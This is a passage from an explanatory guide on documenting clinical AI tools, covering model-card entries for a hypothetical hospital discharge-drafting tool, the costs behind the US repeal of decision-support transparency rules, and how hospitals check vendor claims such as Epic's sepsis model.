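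The last sentence is easy to forget because putting examples in a prompt isn't technically training, but it still affects the output. In London, each of four doctors picked the best summary from an early round, and those four became the examples in the prompt from then on. A model given such examples will tend to copy their length and emphasis, even for patients from a different specialty. Imanov and colleagues suggest that developers record what they measured, how they measured it and what remains unknown, which is a good rule here.

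Unknown training data also make testing harder, since any test case that was ever public may have been used to train the model. The simplest protection is to test on private records that are newer than the model. The training data for GPT-4o ended in October 2023 and the Groningen letters date from April 2025, so the letters cannot have been included. Google names some of the public datasets used to train MedGemma, such as MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays and reports, so a developer who builds on MedGemma knows not to test on those. The developer has no such list for GPT-6 Astra.

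### Evaluation

Benchmark scores are the easiest figures to copy into this entry, and they say little about a drafting tool.

- Weak: "Built on a model that scores 64.7 on HealthBench Professional."

GPT-6 Astra's 64.7 on HealthBench Professional is a length-adjusted score, but readers will take it for a percentage of correct answers. This public test of how models handle clinicians' tasks scores chat answers against criteria, and OpenAI adjusts the result because long answers collect more points. Without the adjustment, the model scored 68.2. The test's creators also chose difficult examples about 3.5 times as often as they occurred in the original pool, and about a third of the examples come from doctors who were deliberately trying to make models fail, according to the abstract that Wizwand reproduces. The score is useful for comparing models, but a hospital cannot use it to predict how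 often a summary of a week's notes will be wrong.

The scores on the MedGemma card can mislead in a similar way. The larger text-only model scored 84% on AfriMed-QA by answering 21 of 25 questions correctly, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 94%. It scored 89.8% on a set of medical exam questions when the best of five attempts was taken, and 87.7% with one attempt. Documentation for a product that queries the model once per question should report the 87.7%, if it reports either score.

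Larkfield needs its own test, on its own task.

- Weak: "98% accurate."
- Better: "We drew 300 patients at random from those who left three hospitals in June 2026, and WardDraft 2.3 wrote one draft for each. Two senior doctors, who had no part in building WardDraft, separately compared every unedited draft with the full record. A third settled disagreements. They looked for clinically important errors, meaning omissions, false statements or inventions that could have harmed the patient or changed treatment if nobody had corrected them. They found such errors in 6 drafts, or 2% (95% interval 0.9% to 4.3%)."

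The range from 0.9% to 4.3% is a Wilson interval, which shows how far chance alone could have moved the result. If the true rate were 4.3%, a sample of 300 drafts would contain about 13 bad ones on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 3.5, so a count of 6 would be two standard deviations below the average. If the true rate were 0.9%, the average would be about 2.7 with a standard deviation of 1.6, and 6 would be two standard deviations above. True rates outside this range would rarely produce 6 bad drafts.

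If the doctors had found no errors, Larkfield still could not have written "0%", because 300 error-free drafts are compatible with a true error rate of about 1%. At that rate, the chance that all 300 would be error-free is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free drafts gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate, so lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free drafts.

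With Groningen's 1,065 discharges in a week, a 2% rate would mean about 21 drafts a week with an important error before any doctor edited them. The interval would give a range of about 10 to 46.

The calculation assumes that the drafts are independent. MedAgentBrief wrote 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges because it produced a new one every night. If Larkfield had reviewed 300 nightly drafts from 90 patients, the same omission could have appeared in several drafts, and the interval would understate the uncertainty. This is why the good wording includes "one draft for each".

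### Defining an error and choosing the judges

Two teams can examine the same drafts and report very different rates of omission and hallucination, depending on what they compare the drafts with. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines an omission as clinically important information that is in the reference text, is necessary for safe care and is missing from the output. It defines a hallucination as clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor implies. These definitions are usable, but if the reference is the doctor's own summary, an omission that the doctor also made does not count, and a true fact that only the model included counts as a hallucination. Comparing the drafts with the full record avoids both problems but takes much longer.

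The cutoff for "clinically important" has at least as large an effect. Stanford's doctors found omissions in 25 of 100 drafts but rated only one draft as likely to cause moderate harm, so a card could accurately have reported 25% or 1%, depending on the cutoff. Published harm scales also differ. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* used a scale from 0 to 7 for summaries of 100 hospital stays. The average was 0.84 for the model's summaries and 0.36 for the doctors', and one model summary scored 4 or more.

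That study also had a comparison, which a card should have wherever possible, because a 2% error rate is easier to judge beside the rate for doctors. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* scored ward round records for patients with acute poisoning and found serious potential for harm in 8 of 256 records by DeepSeek, 5 of 256 by ChatGPT and 2 of 256 by doctors.

The judges should be independent of the product. In London, the doctors who judged the final nine test summaries had helped to write the prompt. They would have signed eight of the nine (89%), most of them after minor changes, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 57% to 98%.

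Larkfield could also have used language models as judges. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians listed the key facts for each patient, and a "jury" of models checked the summaries against the list. The jury's agreement with a panel of seven doctors had a kappa of 81%, compared with 67% for a single expert. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. This is good enough for frequent retesting, but the developer must still disclose that models did the judging, and the jury may miss invented statements about anything not on the list.

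Outputs also vary between runs. Mehri and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words, to 0 and generated each summary once. They did not test whether a second run would have differed, and hosted models can vary even at that setting. If an error appears in one run out of five, a single run will miss it 80% of the time. Larkfield could summarize 50 of its records five times each and add a line such as "In 3 of 50 records, an important error appeared in some runs but not others. Pressing 'regenerate' may add or remove an error."

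### The same entry for an alert

A sepsis alert would need different figures, because its output is either right or wrong. A hospital can work out the positive predictive value for its own wards from the sensitivity, the specificity and the prevalence of sepsis there:

- Formula: (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).
- With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity: 0.08 ÷ 0.17, or about 47%, at 10% prevalence, and 0.016 ÷ 0.114, or about 14%, at 2%.

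The developer must therefore state both the prevalence in the test and the threshold used. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms, which changes the other performance figures.

- Weak: "Detects sepsis with 90% specificity."
- Better: "At a score of 0.6 or more, the alert caught 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 10% of other patients. In our test, 10% of patients had sepsis and 47% of alerts were correct. Where 2% of patients have sepsis, expect about 14% of alerts to be correct."

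A drafting tool has no score threshold, but the harm cutoff plays a similar role. The mix of patients affects the tool's error rate much as prevalence affects an alert's, because long, complicated stays contain more information that a model could leave out.

### Known failures

- Weak: "AI can make mistakes. Always check the output."
- Better: "The 6 drafts with important errors had these problems: a finished antibiotic course missing (2), a pending test result missing (1), a stopped blood thinner missing (1), 'moderate' heart valve disease written as 'severe' (1), and an invented follow-up appointment (1). WardDraft produced no draft at all for 4 other patients."

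The weak version is true of every product and doesn't tell a doctor where to look first. The better one gives a short list to check. Failures to produce a draft belong here because evaluations can easily omit them. In Groningen, the tool failed to generate 6 summaries, and the researchers excluded those cases before calculating any scores.

Before its own test, Larkfield can collect failures of similar tools and then check for them. The valve error is a real one from *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, in which doctors reported missing and confusing information more often than hallucinations. In the poisoning study, models sometimes assigned critically ill patients too low a level of nursing care. *AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn* (2026) reports that senior doctors raised concerns about omissions in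 a pilot at a London hospital trust. A developer who lists only hallucinations, the best-known problem, probably leaves out most of the risk.

### Subgroup results

Each group needs a count as well as a percentage, since most groups in a test of 300 are small.

- Weak: "Performs consistently across patient groups."
- Better: "Important errors: 3 of 110 patients aged 80 or over and 3 of 190 younger patients. Among patients who needed an interpreter, 1 of 22 (interval about 1% to 22%). We cannot tell from these numbers whether the rate differs between groups."

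The Groningen study covered 61 summaries from internal medicine, 9 from the lung department and 3 from dentistry. Nine drafts without an error would still be compatible with a true error rate of about 28%. Averages also hide differences, as the median correctness score was 5 out of 5 in every department but neurology's scores were spread from 2 to 5.

A language model can also be tested for bias without more patients. The developer takes a set of notes, changes only the patient's sex or ethnicity, and compares the drafts. Mehri and colleagues suggest varying age and sex in this way in future work. Asking a doctor whether a single draft looks biased is not a substitute, because the bias may show only in comparison with what the tool would have written about someone else.

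### Human review

- Weak: "A clinician remains in the loop at all times."
- Better: "The doctor who signs must check the draft against the medication chart, the list of pending results and the notes from the last two days. We have not measured how many errors this check catches."

Developers often use this entry as the answer to every other weakness on the card, so they should give the hospital some evidence that review works. The existing evidence is mixed. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, junior doctors at New York University had 10 minutes with the record and 3 minutes to edit each summary. Senior doctors rated the edited versions and still found more invented content in the model's summaries than in the doctors'. The time limits were artificial, but ward doctors are also short of time.

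Doctors are also least able to review drafts in the cases where drafts help them most. Stanford reports that its physician April Liang found them especially helpful for complex patients with long stays whom she met shortly before discharge. A doctor who has just met a patient can spot a sentence that looks wrong but will struggle to notice what is missing. For stays of more than two weeks, Larkfield might therefore require a second check by someone who knew the patient.

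### Monitoring

The developer should state who checks the tool after installation, how many drafts they check, how they choose them and what result would lead to action.

- Weak: "We continuously monitor quality."
- Better: "Each month, two doctors at your hospital compare 50 randomly chosen drafts with the record. If 4 or more have an important error, we pause WardDraft there and tell all customers within two working days."

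The sample size and the alarm threshold need to be checked together. If the true error rate stays at 2%, a sample of 50 will reach four errors only about 2% of the time, so false alarms will be rare. But if the rate triples to 6%, the sample will reach four errors only about a third of the time in any one month. Larkfield should pool results from several months or hospitals, and state in the card that a single month's sample can miss a serious decline.

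A pilot of AI scribes reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* shows what kind of review is practical. Over two months, 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes and reviewed 356 of them for wrongly included material, omissions, hallucinations and bias. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if uncorrected.

Many vendors would rather count edits, which take no extra work to collect, but doctors edit for style as well as for facts. The New York doctors changed 31.5% of the model's text but only 2.4% of its meaning. To separate the two, *Actionable Feedback* (2026) counts an edit as reasonable only if the details it adds appear in a clinician-written summary and the details it removes conflict with that summary. This method still cannot detect an omission that no doctor noticed. *OmitEHR* (2026) studies automatic detection of omissions.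 A developer that adopts such a method should report how often it agrees with doctors, as for any other judge.

### Change log

Each change needs a date, the part that changed, the result of retesting, and what the hospital should do about it.

- Weak: "Bug fixes and performance improvements."
- Better: "12 October 2026, version 2.3. New base model, GPT-6 Astra. On the same 300 records, drafts with important errors fell from 9 to 6, which could be chance. Drafts are shorter and leave out family history more often. If you tested version 2.2 on your own patients, repeat the test."

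Laboratories' system cards are good examples for this entry. OpenAI added six dated notes to the GPT-6 Astra card between 9 and 29 September. In one, the company said it had corrected the HealthBench figures because a test was misconfigured. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Fable 5 two days after publication, because some figures had the wrong model name and one result had the wrong effort setting beside it. Larkfield should correct mistakes in its own card in the same way and keep the old versions available, since a hospital investigating an incident from August will need the card as it stood in August.

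These corrections are also a reason to link to a supplier's figures instead of copying them. A developer who copied the HealthBench score on 3 September had a wrong number in their card by the 22nd.

### The one-screen version for clinicians

The full record would run to several pages, which suits a governance committee. A doctor with a draft open needs much less. HTI-1 allowed for this, since developers could provide the information "via direct display, drill down, or link out", as HIMSS put it. Larkfield would therefore write two layers, with the short one beside the draft. How clinicians respond to different formats is a matter for evidence, but the short layer might look like this:

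> **WardDraft 2.3: draft hospital course**
>
> - **Use for:** adults leaving a general medical ward. You edit and sign.
> - **Not for:** medication lists, patient instructions, children, maternity or intensive care.
> - **Reads:** doctors' notes only. It does not see the medication chart, test results or scans.
> - **Errors:** about 2 in 100 unedited drafts had an error that could have harmed the patient or changed treatment (6 of 300; the true figure could be 1 to 4 in 100).
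> - **Often missing:** finished antibiotics, stopped medicines, pending results.
> - **Check before signing:** medication chart, pending results, follow-up appointments.
> - **Last change:** 12 October 2026, new base model.
> - **Report a problem**

The short layer leaves out the benchmark scores, the prompt and the training data because they would not change what a doctor does with the draft. Each line should link to the matching entry in the full record, so that a doctor who doubts the "2 in 100" can see in one click how errors were defined and who judged them.

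Larkfield should produce the short version and the full record from a single file, because if staff update them by hand, the short version will eventually be out of date. The version number on the screen should come from the running software, and WardDraft should show a warning if it does not match the number on the full record. Once the hospital has tested WardDraft on its own patients, its result should appear above the vendor's, with the number of drafts and the date, for example "At this hospital: 3 of 120 drafts, November 2026."

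## What the documents cost to write and keep current

Writing a card like WardDraft's takes a developer days, and testing the product well enough to fill it in takes far longer. In the United States, the expense became one of the grounds for repealing the source attribute and risk-management duties. ONC estimated that ending them would save makers of certified health IT between $6.8 million and $58.4 million a year. The estimate relied on forecasts made before the duties began and did not count what hospitals will spend to get the same information themselves.

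### Where the money goes

| Cost | What it would involve for WardDraft | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| First writing | Collecting versions, uses, inputs and known failures from engineers and clinicians | The developer |
| New evidence | Comparing drafts with full records | The developer, and each hospital that runs its own test |
| Screens | Building the place in the health record where users read and edit the entries | The record-software vendor |
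| Updates | Retesting and rewriting after a new prompt or base model | The developer, and each hospital that repeats its test |
| Legal review | Deciding what to disclose about the prompt, the data and the base model | The developer, and sometimes the base model's supplier |

A hospital that builds its own tool, as Duke did, pays for all five.

Writing the first version is probably the smallest of these costs. The radiotherapy card AID-RT is among the longest templates, with 198 fields. If all of them applied and each took ten minutes, filling in the card would take 33 hours.

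Gathering the evidence takes much more time than writing the document. If a doctor needs 20 minutes to compare one draft with the whole record, about as long as April Liang says it takes to write a summary, then Larkfield's test, in which two doctors each checked 300 drafts, would take 200 hours, plus the third doctor's time on disagreements. Supporting a claim that the error rate is below 0.1% requires 3,000 error-free drafts, and checking them the same way would take 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year.

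Monitoring costs more than the original test because it never stops. The monthly check that Larkfield promises in WardDraft's card takes 400 hours a year at each customer hospital, which has to supply the doctors.

Updates spread the work in the same way. When Larkfield changes its base model, it repeats its 200-hour test. If ten customers had each tested the old version on 120 of their own records, repeating those tests would take them another 800 hours in total, four times as many as Larkfield spends. A jury of language models, like the one the Stanford team tried, could do much of the repeat reading, though someone would still have to check its work.

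Legal review is the hardest item to price. A lawyer can even make a card cheaper to write by removing the entries that would have taken the most work.

### The official estimate for the American requirement

When ONC wrote HTI-1, it estimated how many hours developers would need to meet the decision-support requirement, and it repeated those estimates in its proposal to repeal the requirement. A developer would spend 2,200 to 4,600 hours making a product comply. It would then spend up to 1,085 hours a year updating source attributes and up to 285 hours on risk management, depending on how many tools it supplied. The 1,085 hours would allow one hour a year for each of the 31 attributes for 35 predictive tools.

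To estimate savings from the forecast, ONC assumed that maintaining the decision-support software takes 12% of the initial work each year, and that the repeal removes 80% of that. It added all the hours for updates and risk management, then multiplied the total by the 232 certified products with the feature (from 183 developers) and by $139 an hour. The rate is twice the average wage of an American software developer, $69.50, to cover benefits and overheads.

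| Work that the repeal ends | Hours per product per year | Cost per year, all 232 products |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining the software | 211 to 442 | $6.8 million to $14.3 million |
| Updating source attributes | 0 to 1,085 | $0 to $35.0 million |
| Risk management | 0 to 285 | $0 to $9.2 million |
| Total | 211 to 1,812 | $6.8 million to $58.4 million |

The split between the two kinds of yearly update is worked out from ONC's hours; the totals are ONC's own.

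The range is wide because both ends are based on unlikely cases. The low end applies if no product has any predictive tools to document. The high end applies if every product has as many as ONC thought possible and each product needs nearly one full-time employee for upkeep. The actual cost is somewhere between, and ONC gave no central figure. The high end may also count some work twice, because it multiplies HTI-1's hours for updates by the 232 products, and those hours may have been meant for each of the 183 developers. Counting by developer would lower the high end to about $49 million.

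A more serious weakness is that nobody measured the actual costs. Developers had been complying for almost a year when ONC proposed the repeal, so it could have asked a sample of them what they had spent. Instead it counted its own forecast from HTI-1 as a saving. For the criteria it planned to remove outright, ONC wrote that it was "not aware of any published evidence" on yearly upkeep costs as a share of initial work, and it devised its own scoring method. The resulting shares ranged from 2% for automatic log-out to 28% for reconciling records from other providers. The 12% for decision support is a similar judgement.

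Such forecasts can also be too low. ONC once estimated that usability testing would cost the industry $5.0 million to $6.7 million. After developers said that companies were each repeatedly spending more than $200,000, ONC raised the estimate in the proposal to between $22.1 million and $33.1 million a year. Vendors' complaints about the decision-support hours may be just as well founded. The $139 rate is also likely to be too low, at least for hours worked by doctors and lawyers.

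At ONC's 2025 wage and product count, the initial 2,200 to 4,600 hours of work per product would cost $71 million to $148 million in total. Vendors have already spent most of that and will recover little of it. The repeal does spare new entrants some of the work, which is the more persuasive part of ONC's argument about competition.

### Why the $1.55 billion is the wrong number

Many accounts of the repeal mention a much larger figure alongside the model cards. In the summary of Pennic's article, for instance, removing 14 criteria and eliminating the cards saves $1.55 billion. That figure covers all of HTI-5 and is a present value, the worth today of savings that ONC expects to continue forever. ONC estimated the savings at $108.1 million a year from 2027 and discounted them at 7%, and $108.1 million divided by 0.07 is about $1.54 billion.

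The same division gives the proposal's line for decision support a present value of $97 million to $835 million, which covers source attributes and risk management together. The yearly range is the more suitable figure to quote for the cost of the cards, as long as it is described as the proposal's estimate and checked against the impact analysis in section VII of the final rule, which may have revised it.

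The headline total is also a poor guide to the saving from any single requirement. The eCQI Resource Center, a federal site on quality measurement, puts the projected saving from the proposal at $1.53 billion. The proposal would have removed 34 criteria, and the final rule removed 14. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) calls the final rule significantly scaled back, yet the projected saving rose slightly, so ONC must have changed its estimates as well as the list of criteria to remove. HHS expected the whole proposal to save developers more than 1.4 million hours in the first year. Decision support would account for at most 30% of those hours, and possibly as little as 3%.

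The summary of GAO's report to Congress says the rule reduces burden, but the detailed text attributes that claim to HHS. GAO was checking whether HHS had followed the required procedure, so its report doesn't settle whether the rule reduces burden.

### The benefits on the other side

HTI-1's impact analysis also predicted benefits, including up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models. Spread evenly, that is $300 million a year, and about a fifth of it would have covered the highest estimate of the yearly cost of upkeep.

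Whether the money spent on documentation helps patients with sepsis depends on several steps. Someone at the hospital has to read and understand the entries, then act on them by choosing a different model, changing the threshold or switching the alert off. The change has to lead to more cases being caught early or fewer false alarms, and nurses and doctors have to respond to it. HTI-1 could require only an earlier step, that vendors supply the information, and only for models that came with certified software.

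Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, reports ONC's view that it had seen no benefits to justify the cost of the requirements, and that they fell on a fairly limited group of developers.

The doubt is reasonable, but vendors had to comply only from December 31, 2024, and ONC proposed the repeal 363 days later. Hospitals rarely replace a record system within a year, and a hospital that used an attribute to reset an alert would have had no reason to tell ONC. ONC also did not count the lost sepsis benefit as a cost of repeal. The only cost it counted was $284,132 for 644 people to spend four hours each reading the rule.

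The two rules also rest on opposite predictions about investment. In HTI-1, ONC expected transparency to encourage companies to develop predictive tools and hospitals to use them. Two years later it argued that the burden of transparency was deterring investors. Both are plausible, and ONC could have gathered some evidence for one or the other by counting the predictive tools in certified products before and after 2025.

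### The vendors' case

The EHR Association, the trade body for companies that sell electronic health records, argued against the requirement in a 2025 letter, objecting to the burden and to rules that applied to certified vendors but not to other technology firms. When the final rule came out, the EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. The statement did not mention model cards.

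Writing the documents is only part of the burden that developers complain about. Gayed points out that for each certification criterion, a company must build a feature to a federal specification, have an accredited body test it, document it, and keep it current through each release. Gayed's newsletter was recommending shares in Oracle, which sells certified record software, but the description is fair. Deadlines added to the work, and Fox reports in *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* that developers had long worried about the scope of the transparency work and the time allowed for it. ONC had also left privacy and security requirements off the new decision-support criterion, which it called an oversight. Its correction took effect on 15 January 2025, two weeks after developers had to comply with the criterion.

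The complaint about unequal treatment is the stronger of the two. Of the 444 developers with certified products in May 2025, 183 had the decision-support feature. A start-up with no certified software could sell an AI scribe directly to hospitals without having to describe it, even if a competing vendor had to describe its own. Extending the duty to the start-up would have removed this unfairness, but ONC had no power over companies outside its voluntary programme, so Congress or another agency would have had to do it.

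One reply to the vendors is that they need this information whether or not the rule is repealed, because a company should know who its model is for, what data it uses and how often it is wrong. The FDA also expects most of the same facts before it will accept that a tool that suggests treatments is not a device. On this view, HTI-1 added only the cost of displaying the information. The argument holds for intended use and known limitations. It is weaker for the screens, the certification tests and the yearly review of unchanged entries, which a sensible company would not have paid for unless required to.

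### What hospitals now pay

The second reply is that the cost has moved to hospitals. Nonalgorithmic argues that the attributes have become a contract term, which each hospital must now request when it buys a tool and again at every model update. Monitoring also falls to the hospital, because no federal rule requires developers to keep monitoring a predictive tool after it is installed.

By a rough calculation, a little extra work at each hospital would cancel the saving. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals. If each spent eight hours a year asking for, reading and chasing information that the software used to show, the total would match ONC's low estimate of the hours vendors save. Matching the high estimate would take 70 hours each. Many hospitals buy through larger systems, which would spread the work, and some would have spent those hours under HTI-1 anyway. Still, 70 hours is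 less than a fifth of the time WardDraft's monthly checks would take at a single site.

The repeal is unlikely to lower prices for hospitals. In HTI-1, ONC assumed that vendors might pass their costs on through higher fees, but in the repeal it assumed that they would put the savings into new products rather than directly cut what users pay.

ONC took the hospitals' side on another part of the same rule. It had planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, which by its own figures cost vendors a combined $4.1 million to $8.1 million a year. Providers answered that they would have to verify those features themselves, and small and rural hospitals, which have the least bargaining power, worried most about getting them into contracts. ONC kept all 13. Gayed defends the distinction by arguing that buyers cannot easily check security for themselves, while the way a vendor explains its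 AI is a design choice. For much of the information at issue, the opposite seems true. A hospital can find out in a minute whether a screen locks itself, but it can't find out which patients were in a model's training data unless the vendor tells it.

Vendors will also have to repeat the work. Under HTI-1 a vendor wrote one set of entries for all its customers, but now it may get a different questionnaire from each, which adds costs for both the vendor and the hospitals. Shared templates such as CHAI's would cut those costs if enough hospitals accepted them in place of their own forms. A hospital with little money for review would do well to start with a completed template and spend its own hours on what the template leaves out.

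Some of the money buys information that no vendor would have supplied. Nonalgorithmic cites records from Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation, in which software helps decide whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, which means they reversed more than half of the cases the AI had not approved. These are payment decisions, so the rates don't apply to a sepsis alert or a drafting tool, but a hospital that logs what its reviewers change, and how long they take, would learn both the error rate and what it costs to find the errors.

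### European estimates

The European Commission estimated the cost of complying with the AI Act when it proposed the law in 2021. It expected the supplier of an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, to spend about €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 on checks by an outside body. It expected organisations using the system to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

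These sums are far smaller than ONC's, which reach about $250,000 a year for one product. Part of the gap arises because the Commission counted one AI system at a time, while a certified record system may contain dozens of predictive tools. But the Commission also averaged over every industry and wrote before hospitals used language models to draft notes. Larkfield's 200 hours of doctors' reading would cost more than €7,000 at any rate above €35 an hour. Device makers can add the AI Act's material to the technical file they already keep, so the extra writing may be modest, and the money would again go mainly to testing.

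### Letting a model draft the card

Much of a card restates other documents, so a language model can write a first draft. The radiologists' ATLAS library already offers such drafts, but its automated checks of format and links would not catch a wrong number that is correctly formatted.

For a product like WardDraft, the version numbers, inputs, contacts and change log are somewhere in the company's files. A model that copies them into the card will save time, and an engineer can spot its mistakes. Often only the people who ran the pilot know how the product has failed, which groups it wasn't tested on and which uses are excluded. A model asked to write those entries from a marketing brochure and a technical manual will tend to write weak ones.

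Omissions are the main error to watch for in a draft, as they are in discharge summaries, because nothing in the text shows that a limitation is missing. A developer can measure them with little effort. Before seeing the draft, someone who worked on the tests writes down the ten facts that a hospital most needs, then counts how many the draft contains. Even a perfect draft saves only part of the 33 hours of writing and none of the 200 hours of reading records.

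## How a hospital checks a vendor's document

By the time a card reaches a hospital, the vendor has already chosen which patients to test on, what to count as an error and which figures to show. The governance committee has to find out whether those choices suit its own wards, and then hold the vendor to what it wrote. It can work through eight steps:

1. Get the full card, the documents it cites and the version number of the product on offer. Ask before agreeing a price, when the vendor has most reason to answer.
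2. Check the card for gaps. Mark each entry as answered, vague or missing, and send the vendor a single list of questions.
3. Compare the vendor's test patients, wards, languages and ways of writing notes with the hospital's own.
4. Test the tool on the hospital's own patients or records, without showing the output to the staff who treat them.
5. Set conditions: which wards and staff may use the tool, what they must check, and what result would make the hospital switch it off.
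6. Write the vendor's continuing duties into the contract. If the vendor won't allow a test before signing, make the purchase depend on the result.
7. Monitor the tool in use and compare it with the local test.
8. Return to step 2 whenever the vendor changes the product, and repeat as much as the change warrants.

One named person should be responsible for finishing the list. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a federal survey in which 74% of American hospitals said that several people or groups were accountable for evaluating predictive tools, and a quarter named four. Having several reviewers helps, but when four parties are accountable, each can assume that another has read the card.

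A committee with dozens of tools to review also needs a quick route for some of them. *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a scheme that gives applications from known and trusted vendors a fast review and riskier tools a comprehensive one. It is sensible to sort tools by risk, but not by how familiar the vendor is. Of the hospitals that use predictive tools, 80% get at least some from the company that supplies their record system, and the sepsis model described below came from the most familiar of those companies.

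### Looking for gaps

Audits of vendors' documents show a hospital where to look first. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) combined 15 published guidelines on reporting models into a list of 220 separate items. Four reviewers then checked Epic's briefs for 12 of its widely used models against this list. The median brief covered 39% of the items, and the best covered 47%.

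That figure overstates the problem, because 77 of the 220 items appeared in only one guideline and no vendor would try to supply them all. The pattern of omissions is more useful. Every Epic brief defined the outcome the model predicted and gave its intended use, its AUC and a test on data from the developer's own sources. Half or fewer included external validation, a measure of uncertainty or an account of how the model handled missing data. Results by sex, race or ethnicity were also often absent. Another hospital would need this missing information to predict its own results. The audit is out of date because Epic has since had to comply with HTI-1, but a committee can still use the omissions as its first questions.

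Regulatory approval does not fill the gaps in a vendor's document. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024, giving each up to 17 points for reporting details such as the source and size of the training data, the patients' demographics and the device's performance. The average was 3.3. Summaries for devices authorised after the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts issued principles for good machine learning practice in 2021 scored only 0.88 points higher. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no performance figure. An earlier review of 692 devices, by Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), found that 3.6% of the summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity and that 82% left out their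 ages.

These scores measure only what the public can read. The manufacturer gave the FDA a much longer file, so a figure missing from the summary often exists elsewhere. A hospital buying an authorised device should ask the manufacturer for the study report behind the summary, and take a refusal into account when deciding whether to buy.

When a product is built on a language model, information is often missing because the model's developer has not disclosed it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before, but some of the questions had changed, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about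 training data, computing power and what happens once people use the models. WardDraft's vendor, Larkfield, could not answer a hospital's questions on those subjects even if it wanted to. The committee should therefore mark "unknown to the vendor" separately from "the vendor did not say", because it can do something about the second.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's record software runs in more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 the company released a model that scored every inpatient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals started using it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, which would make the model fairly good.

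Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The study covered 38,455 hospital stays from late 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so 12% of the flags were right, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total. It seldom found patients whom doctors had overlooked, since only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics promptly.

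Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients. A low threshold may partly explain the number of false alarms, but it can't explain the AUC, which does not depend on any threshold.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, gives three likely reasons for the difference. Nobody has measured how much each contributed.

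- Epic had trained and tested the model against a nonclinical label for sepsis. Labels of this kind come from billing codes, which staff assign after the patient has gone home and which may not record when the illness began. The Michigan team used clinical signs with times attached.
- The model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the score rises, and the patient later gets a diagnosis of sepsis. On paper the model has predicted the diagnosis, but the doctor got there first.
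- The hospitals that supplied Epic's data differed from others in their patients and in how they worked.

Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients or stays and found an AUC of 0.65. Almost all of the variation between sites (99.7%) was beyond what chance would produce. The same researchers found a much smaller gap for Epic's model of unplanned readmission, with an AUC of 0.70 against the company's 0.73. A vendor's figure can therefore be close to external results, but a committee can't tell from the figure alone whether it is.

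In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different method and lets each hospital tune it on its own past patients. After four health systems had tuned it, Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits. It performed better than the first version at every site and every threshold. The results also supported Epic's own AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, though the researchers had to cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for that figure.

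To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it had a chance to predict:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who developed sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
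| Sepsis cases left out because no usable score came in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

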